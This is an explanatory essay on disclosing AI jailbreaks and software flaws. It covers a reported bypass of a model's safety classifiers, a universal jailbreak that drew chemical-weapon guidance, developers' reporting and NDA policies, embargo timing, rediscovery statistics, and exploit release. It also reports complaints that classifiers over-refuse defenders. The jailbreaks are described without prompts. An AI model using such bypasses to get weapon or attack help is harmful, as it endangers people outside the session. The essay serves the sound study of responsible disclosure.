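Anthropic also explained that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra refusals a "safety margin". In its view, Amazon's technique had bypassed some of these refusals but had not unlocked dangerous capabilities.

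Katie Moussouris, who explained Microsoft's move to coordinated disclosure in 2010 and now runs Luta Security, received Amazon's report privately from Anthropic. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly listed vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They also needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. She did not consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws in the same way every day. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

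Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could learn where the flaws in a piece of code are by asking a model to fix them.

Moussouris was partly right about the repair. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the technique in under three weeks, but it also raises more false alarms, as she had predicted. She later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their work.

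The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question. If weaker models could produce the same results, the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and count as informational on the draft scale. However, Anthropic ran the tests, chose the outside reviewer and published the scale. About a hundred security professionals also argued that other models could do the same work, in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about this finding.

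The government was also worried about more than the outputs in the report. In the first days after a release, nobody can be sure that a narrow bypass will stay narrow. That uncertainty might justify a short pause while experts check, but it is a weak reason to bar every foreign national from a model with 90 minutes' warning.

A report of a significant jailbreak to Anthropic is likely to reach the US government as well. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government in return for the lifting of the controls. Anthropic has also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.

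Seeking a second opinion can also cause trouble. Kahn cites an Axios report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have made matters worse because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

### Which companies accept reports

Amazon's researchers easily got Anthropic's attention, but Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and most people who find a jailbreak don't work for one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the reporting policies an outsider would find at 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from the lists of the market research firm Gartner. They searched the companies' websites and the main reporting platforms.

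Of the companies studied, 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Another 40% ran a **bug bounty**, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and most of the rest accepted reports without paying. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that supply the models, by contrast, 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

Whether a company accepts a report depends heavily on the kind of flaw. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction (copying a model by querying it) accepted reports of that. Only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. A jailbreak mostly threatens people outside the company, but model extraction threatens the company's intellectual property, and Piao and colleagues suggest that this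 is why companies welcome reports of it.

Google justified its refusal by saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense if a security flaw means a way into someone else's account. It makes less sense when the user is asking for help with a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

The study covers written policies up to August 2025 and did not test how companies respond to reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe their own experience of reporting in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address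 that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for reporting problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

As of August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave knew of only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A company can exclude jailbreaks while supporting AI security research in general. Piao and colleagues had put Google and Meta among the nine companies that most actively encouraged AI reports.

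Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a single bad answer but could not describe a method or learn whether anyone had read the report. They also dispute that fixes must take long, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

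The Fable 5 classifier supports them on a specific technique. Google is right that the underlying weakness will outlast any one fix, but that is a poor reason to refuse a report. A developer that can't fix a problem quickly can still watch for people exploiting it and decide how much to restrict the model in the meantime.

### Signing a confidentiality agreement

A developer that accepts jailbreak reports may require researchers to keep the jailbreaks confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions,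 findings and communications.

Unlike an ordinary embargo, the agreements have no end date. They can also prevent a warning from reaching others who need it. If a jailbreak works on models from several companies, it isn't clear whether a participant who has reported it to one company may tell the others. The public may never learn whether the developer fixed the problem or how long the fix took.

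The developer also decides how serious the finding is, often by criteria the researcher can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to understate how serious findings are, since they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave's organisation has close contacts with several developers but finds that they still dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

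Fear of lawsuits may also discourage a company from acknowledging a report at all, because a record showing that it knew of a risk could help someone sue it for negligence. This explanation is plausible, but an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

There are good reasons to keep a jailbreak confidential. Publishing it before it is fixed could let bad actors get dangerous information from every affected model. Some of the danger remains even after a fix. A correct weapon recipe in the researcher's report would still work, and someone might adapt the prompts to get around the new classifier or try them on a model whose developer never heard about the problem.

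These arguments justify keeping the outputs and the full prompts private, possibly forever, but not a ban on saying that a jailbreak existed, what kind of harm it allowed and when the developer fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar rule, under which researchers could describe their work in general terms after the fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak.

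Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already has looser terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies about it, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about weapons because the export controls put it under pressure. They may be right, but the subjects also differ. The details of a software flaw become much less useful to attackers once users have installed the patch, and nothing comparable happens to the details of a chemical weapon.

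Overly strict terms weaken security because some researchers won't sign them and then have no approved way to report what they find. Commenters on the forum Hacker News raised this objection to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. Anthropic has written that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

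### Better ways to report

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, which advises developers on running a programme for outsiders to report bypasses. According to Professional Security, the advice draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. Developers should define clearly what counts as a successful bypass, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, according to the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

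The two agencies warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several of the hardest questions open, including how to judge severity, how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be. The CJS scale is one attempt to measure severity. The advice would help a willing developer run a good programme, but it doesn't help researchers when the developer doesn't want one.

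A **safe harbour** is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But looking for harmful outputs usually violates a developer's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a safe harbour may not clearly apply when the developer has excluded jailbreaks from its security programme. A researcher should therefore check whether the promise covers the particular test.

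Disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten bills punishes researchers or protects them.

The group was mainly concerned with people who use an AI model to test other systems with permission. It expects developers who must plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks to have one more reason to refuse these users, though it labels this an inference. Connecticut's law comes closest to helping, because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes authorised tests. But it doesn't bar developers from treating those tests as misuse.

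A safe harbour makes it less risky to send a report, but the researcher still has to work out where to send it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and many researchers didn't know which channels existed. Someone whose jailbreak worked on several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company. Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) treats universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem that no single vendor can solve.

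Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting AI flaws. The researcher answers a few questions about the kind of flaw, and the tool then shows only the relevant fields. Six fields are required. The tool produces a standard report that the researcher can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. It also gives guidance on material that could be illegal to attach as evidence, such as child sexual abuse images.

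FLARE-AI removes much of the paperwork and can send reports to CERT/CC, but it can't make a company respond. Sending a report to many recipients also makes the details more likely to leak, so for a universal jailbreak it would be wiser to send most recipients a short description and give the prompts only to those who can act on them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, to handle the whole reporting process. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the finding against a common standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish and pay a bounty funded by the developers. It would also release statistics on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

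This would solve more of the problems than any other proposal. The developer would no longer judge its own failures, and a researcher could warn five companies without negotiating a separate agreement with each. Some of the necessary cooperation already exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members to share information about such weaknesses, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members share.

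The Fable 5 dispute suggests two changes to the plan. The clearing house should grade a finding before it alerts governments, or at least send the grade with the alert, so that officials don't have to guess how serious a jailbreak is. Because developers would pay for the bounties, they should have no say over individual grades.

A clearing house would also need a way to press developers that ignored its reports. CERT/CC generally discloses a vulnerability 45 days after it is reported, even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. A clearing house could hardly publish a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model, but it could announce that a named developer had received a severe report and had not acted on it.

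## Setting how long a finding stays private

CERT/CC's 45-day period gives the vendor time to write and test a patch before attackers see the details. The deadline also keeps the vendor from putting off the fix forever, which an embargo with no end date would allow.

How long a finding should stay private depends on how fast the vendor can work and how long the secret is likely to last. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes an economic model from 2008 in which a coordinator sets a deadline and a vendor decides when to patch. The best deadline in that model falls between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, and gives the vendor enough time to finish the patch while still pressing it to start.

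Landolt and colleagues set out three conditions under which an embargo works. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The vendor must be able to patch it before somebody else finds it. Finally, users must be able to install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an exploit.

### Evidence that publication speeds up patching

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that once a flaw is public, the chance that the vendor releases a patch at any given moment rises by nearly two and a half times. For a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, an increase of that size would raise the daily chance to about 5% and cut customers' average wait from 50 days to about 20. Vendors also patched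 severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were faster than vendors of closed software.

This is good evidence that vendors respond to publication, but a deadline relies on the threat of publication. A vendor may hurry after publication because customers are complaining or attacks have begun, and neither has happened while the flaw is private. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. That would fit with vendors taking CERT/CC's deadline seriously, but they may have paid more attention to CERT/CC for other reasons.

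A threat to publish a flaw works only if the vendor believes it. Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for serious flaws in widely used software since 2014, has been unusually strict about its deadlines. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team has granted five exceptions in twelve years and recorded each one publicly, so vendors have little reason to expect an extension if they ask for one.

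### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other in 2014. The more often people find the same flaw independently, the riskier a long embargo is, because it gives attackers time to find the flaw while users remain unprotected. If independent discovery almost never happens, a finder who publishes before the patch may create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

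Two studies from 2017 estimated rediscovery and got very different results. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had rare access to private data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits were for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public patch. Ablon and Bogart estimated that after a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. On average, an exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years after discovery.

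Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used vendors' own records instead. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. They then counted how many had reports from at least two independent parties. The overall rate was 12.7%, with large differences between products:

| Product | Flaws | Found more than once | Within one month | Within three months |
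|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% | not given | not given |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% | not given | not given |

For the first three months, the gap between the studies is even wider. RAND's rate was below 1%.

Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each study examined. RAND's data came from a group that built working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart thought the group's collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. Most of the flaws were in closed-source software. Herr and colleagues studied open-source products, whose code anyone can read and whose makers mostly pay for reports. Many people search that code with similar tools, so they tend to find the same flaws.

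The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a privately held flaw as found when somebody outside the group made it public. Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the vendor, which can happen while the flaw is still secret. Their method misses anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet, as most attackers would. It also stops picking up rediscoveries once the patch is public, because people then have little reason to report the flaw. It can overcount too, since some people submit the same bug under several names to collect extra rewards.

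So a researcher shouldn't take either number as the chance that an attacker finds a flaw. RAND's figure is a better starting point for an obscure flaw that took months of specialist work to find. The figures for Chrome and Android suit a flaw found in a popular program with common tools. Both studies predate the AI models now used to look for flaws.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that each month there is a chance *p* that somebody else finds a flaw. The flaw stays private for *T* months with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. RAND's yearly figure is equivalent to about 0.5% a month, and the three-month figure for Android to about 7% a month. The table below uses 0.5%, 10% and 30%. The 30% is a guess at what might happen if many people ran the same AI tools on the same code.

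| Chance of rediscovery per month | Still private after one month | After two months | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 99% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 34% |

These numbers leave out the vendors, though they seem to favour short embargoes. In a hypothetical case, 100 vendors each have one flaw to fix and a 90-day deadline. Forty release a patch at the end of the first month, 30 more at the end of the second and 20 at the end of the third. The last ten miss the deadline, and the finder publishes their unpatched flaws.

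A flaw counts as exposed if someone else finds it, or the finder publishes it, before it is patched. If the chance of someone else finding a given flaw is 10% a month, four of the first 40 flaws are exposed, along with about six of the next 30 and five of the 20 after that. The finder publishes another ten, which brings the total to 25.

Now cut the deadline to 30 days. If the vendors don't work any faster, the finder publishes 60 unpatched flaws instead of ten. The shorter deadline then does harm at every rate in the table. It only helps if enough vendors speed up, and the number required depends on the rate of rediscovery:

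| Chance of rediscovery per month | Exposed with a 90-day deadline | Exposed with a 30-day deadline if vendors don't speed up | Vendors that must patch within 30 days for the shorter deadline to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11 | 60 | 90 of 100 |
| 10% | 25 | 64 | 84 of 100 |
| 30% | 50 | 72 | 71 of 100 |

When rediscovery is rare, a 30-day deadline is worthwhile only if almost every vendor that would have met the 90-day deadline can patch within 30 days. At a rediscovery rate of 30% a month, half the flaws get out under the 90-day deadline anyway, so the shorter deadline can be worthwhile even if more of the slow vendors miss it. Even then, the number of vendors that patch within a month has to rise from 40 to 71.

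The example makes short deadlines look better than they should, because it treats a flaw that one other person has found as equally exposed as one the finder has published. The other person may be an honest researcher who also reports it. But the example also ignores how long each flaw stays exposed, which favors long deadlines. An attacker who finds a flaw early in a 90-day embargo may have two months to use it.

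The constant monthly rate is also a simplification. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues recorded came within a month of the first report. For Chrome, the rediscovery rate rose only from 6.9% after one month to 9.5% after three, so ending every embargo after a month would have avoided few of the recorded rediscoveries. Part of this levelling off may be an artefact, because a flaw drops out of the data once the vendor patches it. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that most of the danger falls in the last 60 days of an embargo.

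### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other. Since 2021, Project Zero had given vendors up to 90 days to patch and users another 30 days to install the patch before it published the details. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that from 13 November the team would publish 90 days after the report, regardless of whether or when the vendor had patched. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

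Anthropic uses its own models to find flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. The change covers flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

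Both gave rediscovery as a main reason. Anthropic argued that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and said it was already seeing more rediscovery. It didn't publish a rate, so nobody can tell from the announcement whether the rate is closer to 10% or 30% a month. The duplicate reports that led the Linux maintainers to treat AI-found bugs as public suggest that rediscovery has risen a lot for popular open-source code.

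Project Zero's other reason concerns the time after the patch. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed and therefore where the flaw was. Silvanovich wrote that language models have made this so quick that it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears. On that assumption, the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait after a patch before sharing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45.

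Anthropic's caution is reasonable because less capable attackers may still need the write-up and many users will not have installed the patch. Whether to release working exploit code during this period is a separate decision.

The volume of reports mattered too. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It often had to write to a vendor several times to agree on whether a single bug was fixed, and it could no longer do this for every report. Under the new rule, they don't have to agree. Project Zero will still say whether users are protected, but this won't change the disclosure date.

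The vendors that Project Zero consulted had three objections. Cutting the period immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors might also rush to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones with longer deadlines. And a vendor that had no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

Project Zero accepted these concerns enough to introduce the change in steps. In the worked example, a shorter deadline only helps once most vendors can meet it, so it makes sense to give them more than a year to get ready. But the dates are fixed in advance, and Silvanovich did not make the last step conditional on a set proportion of vendors being able to patch within 30 days. If many vendors are still missing the 60-day deadline at the end of 2027, Project Zero would do well to postpone the last step.

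Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws, while Project Zero gives every flaw the same time. Silvanovich reasoned that severity affects how much harm an attacker can do but not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. Data from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, which Herr and colleagues report, suggest that severity and the likelihood of discovery are related. Researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% in the second tier and 25.8% in the third.

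Anthropic's rule could still be right. A vendor should fix the most dangerous flaws first, and a shorter deadline for them pushes it to do so. But if the vendor misses that deadline, those flaws become public soonest, while still unpatched.

Both policies have exceptions. Each allows seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Anthropic will agree to a different timetable for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Project Zero publishes earlier if the vendor asks or if someone else has already published the details.

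### The backlog of unfixed flaws

A deadline can make a reluctant company pay for a fix, but it doesn't help a volunteer who lacks the time to write one. AI models now find flaws in open-source software much faster than many maintainers can fix them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of such flaws, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

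That means about one flaw in 23 has been fixed. Some of the others may have been reported recently and still be within their deadline, so the count doesn't show that maintainers are ignoring them. But Anthropic acknowledges that it has not disclosed some high- and critical-severity flaws that are past its 90-day deadline. It is giving the maintainers of that software another 30 days before it publishes the reports.

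Anthropic let its first deadline pass without publishing, which spared users a large release of unpatched flaws but gave maintainers a reason to doubt the next deadline. It must now either lose more credibility or publish serious flaws that nobody has fixed. A finder can avoid this choice by sending no more reports than a project can handle. Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large number of findings, and includes a patch or workaround where possible.

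AI tools can also help with the repairs. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool helped maintainers fix more than 3,000 high- and critical-severity flaws (Quartz, 2026). Somebody still has to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else. Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that AI's speed can't override the need for a process driven by people and trust.

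Maintainers of small projects have the strongest case for more time. A company that sells software can hire engineers, and a finder should hold it to the deadline. If a volunteer is working through a long list of findings in good faith, publishing everything on day 30 mostly harms the people who use the software.

### The PHP leak

A flaw can also become public because somebody who knows about it talks. In October 2026 this happened with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that the security company Calif had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both, so two companies had found at least one of the flaws before the public heard of it.

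The response lasted two months and involved far more people than a vendor and a finder. OpenAI and its partners brought in several US government bodies and international partners. OpenAI later turned the experience into a five-stage plan for flaws that affect many products at once:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by asking advanced AI models to look for ways around it.
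2. Selected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might use the time to test a workaround, and a security company might write a filter that blocks the attack.
3. The responders inform governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and service providers.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

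TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the PHP finding leaked early and that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. PHP shipped emergency fixes on 21 October. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

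Early notice is valuable because a hosting company that has already tested a workaround can protect thousands of customers in an hour. But every organisation that is told about a finding may leak it. The formula for rediscovery applies here too. If, for illustration, each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, a finding shared with ten of them has about a 90% chance of staying private, and sharing it with 100 lowers that to about 37%. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak.

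OpenAI's plan limits the damage by giving each organisation only what its job requires. That could range from signs of an attack to look for in network logs to a working exploit. The criteria for choosing organisations would be their role in protecting others, how long they need to act and whether they can keep a secret. Maintainers would make the final decision. This is sensible, but OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". Knowing which program to examine may be enough for a capable model to find the flaw itself.

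The people running an embargo should prepare for it to fail. They can test the fix before telling more people about the finding, and have a workaround and a public warning ready to send. They should also agree in advance who can decide to publish early. Under OpenAI's plan, the responders would reconsider the timetable after a leak, an attack or a public patch that reveals the flaw.

### Weaknesses that no patch removes

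People who set a deadline normally assume that the vendor can finish the repair, but a class-level weakness in AI models may never be fully repaired. An embargo that lasted until the repair was complete would probably fail anyway, because at a rediscovery rate of 10% a month, a finding has an 8% chance of staying secret for two years. The 2017 studies didn't measure rediscovery of weaknesses in AI models, so the rate for those could be higher or lower.

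The closest comparison in ordinary computing is Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that let programs read data they should not have been able to reach. They affected chips from several manufacturers, and software updates could reduce the danger but not change the chips people already owned. Project Zero made a rare exception to its disclosure deadline for them, and is willing to do so again when a delay would help prevent very large-scale harm.

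Such an exception still needs an end date. Anthropic deployed its classifier against the Fable 5 technique in under three weeks, so 30 days looks realistic for a first defence in a hosted model. Reducing the underlying weakness may take until the next model, and a researcher who waited for that would leave users uninformed for months.

Project Zero's new rule suits this situation well because it applies whether or not the flaw is fixed. A researcher could give all the affected developers the same date, and on that date publish the general finding and what each developer had done about it, but not the prompts. The deadline would still pressure the developers, since customers and governments would learn which of them had done nothing.

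The researcher can also reveal that a deadline exists before it expires. Soon after each report, Project Zero lists the vendor, the product and the date, but not the flaw. A similar list for AI models would let outsiders see how long a developer had known about a problem. The list would be riskier if attackers could guess the method from the product's name and the timing, so some entries might have to be vague.

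A deadline is less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded. A delay helps only if it gives someone, such as a company that runs the model and can add its own filter, time to act. Once those companies have had that time, further secrecy mainly keeps other users from learning about the risk.

### Giving defenders the model first

Landolt and colleagues think AI has made all three conditions for a successful embargo harder to meet. If anyone can use the same model to find a flaw, keeping one report secret achieves less. They propose delaying attackers' access to the model instead. A laboratory would give a new model to defenders first and release it to everyone else after a set period.

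They test the idea in a mathematical game. The laboratory first chooses how long to keep the new model from attackers, who must use the previous one in the meantime. A defender and an attacker then race in weekly rounds. In each round, a player can attempt one step on one flaw, and a better model makes the step more likely to succeed. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also try to derive an exploit from it.

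The defender has more steps, so giving both sides the same better model doesn't help them equally. A step with a chance *κ* of succeeding each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a weekly chance of 31% of finding a flaw, 26% of writing an exploit, 31% of writing a patch and 37% of testing it. Shipping a finished patch always takes one week. The attacker then needs about seven weeks on average and the defender about ten. If the attacker only has the older Claude Opus 4.6, whose chances are 22% for finding the flaw and 14% for writing the exploit, the attack takes about twelve weeks on average and the defender usually ships first.

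The full game gives a similar result. When both sides received every new model at the same time, going from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely improved the outcome for defenders. In a game with two flaws, the best policy for releasing Mythos Preview was to give it to defenders 24 weeks early, which lowered the frequency to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model.

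Landolt and colleagues accept that the model supports the strategy but not a precise duration, so the 24 weeks should not be taken as advice. With one flaw instead of two, the best period was about 12 weeks. Five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results, and the cost of delay was an assumption. The model also includes only one laboratory. If a competitor released an equally capable AI model to everyone, the defenders' head start would end that day.

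Anthropic tried early access with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, April 2026) reported that the company restricted the model to give defenders more time to strengthen their systems. Mozilla used its access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. OpenAI has a similar programme, which included thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams by May, according to Quartz.

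The Firefox result shows that a well-staffed defender can use a head start well, though not how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found. Few open-source projects have a security team like Mozilla's. In Landolt and colleagues' game, how quickly defenders wrote and tested patches affected the outcome more than anything the attacker's model could do. If the same is true outside the game, a laboratory that gives maintainers early access should also pay for people to write and test patches, because otherwise the head start will mostly add to the maintainers' backlog.

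## Deciding whether to release working attack code

When an embargo ends, the finder may describe the flaw publicly but still has to decide whether to release working attack code. A description covers what the flaw is, which products it affects and how users can protect themselves. Code lets a reader carry out the attack without understanding it. CERT/CC made this distinction in 2000, when it began to publish flaws on a deadline but still refused to distribute exploits.

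There are several steps between a short advisory and a finished tool:

| What the finder releases | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory naming the product, the danger and the remedy | Install the patch or a workaround | Locate the flaw and write an exploit |
| Technical description | Look for the same error in other software | Write an exploit |
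| Check for whether a system is vulnerable | Find machines that still need the patch | Write an exploit, with a hint about where to look |
| Demonstration that crashes the program | Confirm the flaw and test the patch | Turn the crash into control of the machine |
| Complete exploit inside an attack tool | Rehearse a real attack | Choose a target |

People use "proof of concept" for both a crash demonstration and a nearly finished exploit, so the label is a poor guide to how dangerous a release is.

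Some attack tools don't depend on any particular flaw. A program for controlling a computer after a break-in works on any machine the attacker has already entered. No vendor can patch against it, so there is no obvious date when it becomes safe to publish.

### Why people publish exploits

Metasploit, an open-source framework founded by HD Moore, is the best-known public collection of exploits. It keeps exploits in a common format, so a user can pick one, name a target and choose what happens after the break-in. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems this way. A failed attack is better evidence that a patch works than a list of installed updates, which shows only that the patch is present.

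Exploit code also helps security companies write signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise attacks. It can prove to a doubtful vendor that a flaw is real, and it gives students something to practise on in an industry short of trained people.

Some of these benefits don't require public release. A finder can prove a flaw to the vendor privately and can send the code to companies that write signatures, although small teams and volunteers who write their own would not get it. Students can learn from old exploits. Testing is the strongest reason to release recent code to everyone, because the finder can't know which organisations will want to check their systems.

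Opponents, who tend to work in defence, say that free tools arm attackers and save them the work of building their own. In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak (2020) noted that the two sides had argued for years with very little evidence, and tried to supply some.

### Criminals' use of public attack tools

Paul Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, wrote a program that identifies the patterns dozens of public attack libraries leave in software built with them. He searched Intezer's malware database for those patterns. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that security companies had linked to particular groups, and added 29 tools from the companies' own reports.

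Attackers most often borrowed remote-access tools and libraries for running code inside another program's memory. Groups of every skill level borrowed code. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and forgot to remove text that identified them. More skilled criminals adapted the tools, and the most capable groups, many of them state-sponsored, worked them into their own toolsets.

Public attack tools can help even the strongest attackers, although Shevlane and Dafoe argued that code mostly helps less capable ones. For two years, Turla, a sophisticated group, used the public tool Metasploit for its initial break-ins. If an attempt failed, the victim found only traces of a tool that anybody could have used. Turla could presumably have written its own tool, but a private tool would not have hidden the group's identity as well.

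The map shows which tools attackers chose, but not what they would have done without them. Some would have written or bought a substitute, but nobody has measured how much time or money that would have taken. The method also finds only borrowed code, so it can't show what share of attacks use it.

Reusing public code can also make attackers easier to detect. Litvak turned the reused code into signatures, which are harder to evade than signatures based on text. In June 2020, Intezer searched for one public library and found Lazarus group tools that almost no security product had detected. Litvak remained undecided about the ethics of releasing attack code. He doubted the value of tools that contain everything needed for an intrusion, and said that hard data on the benefits was missing.

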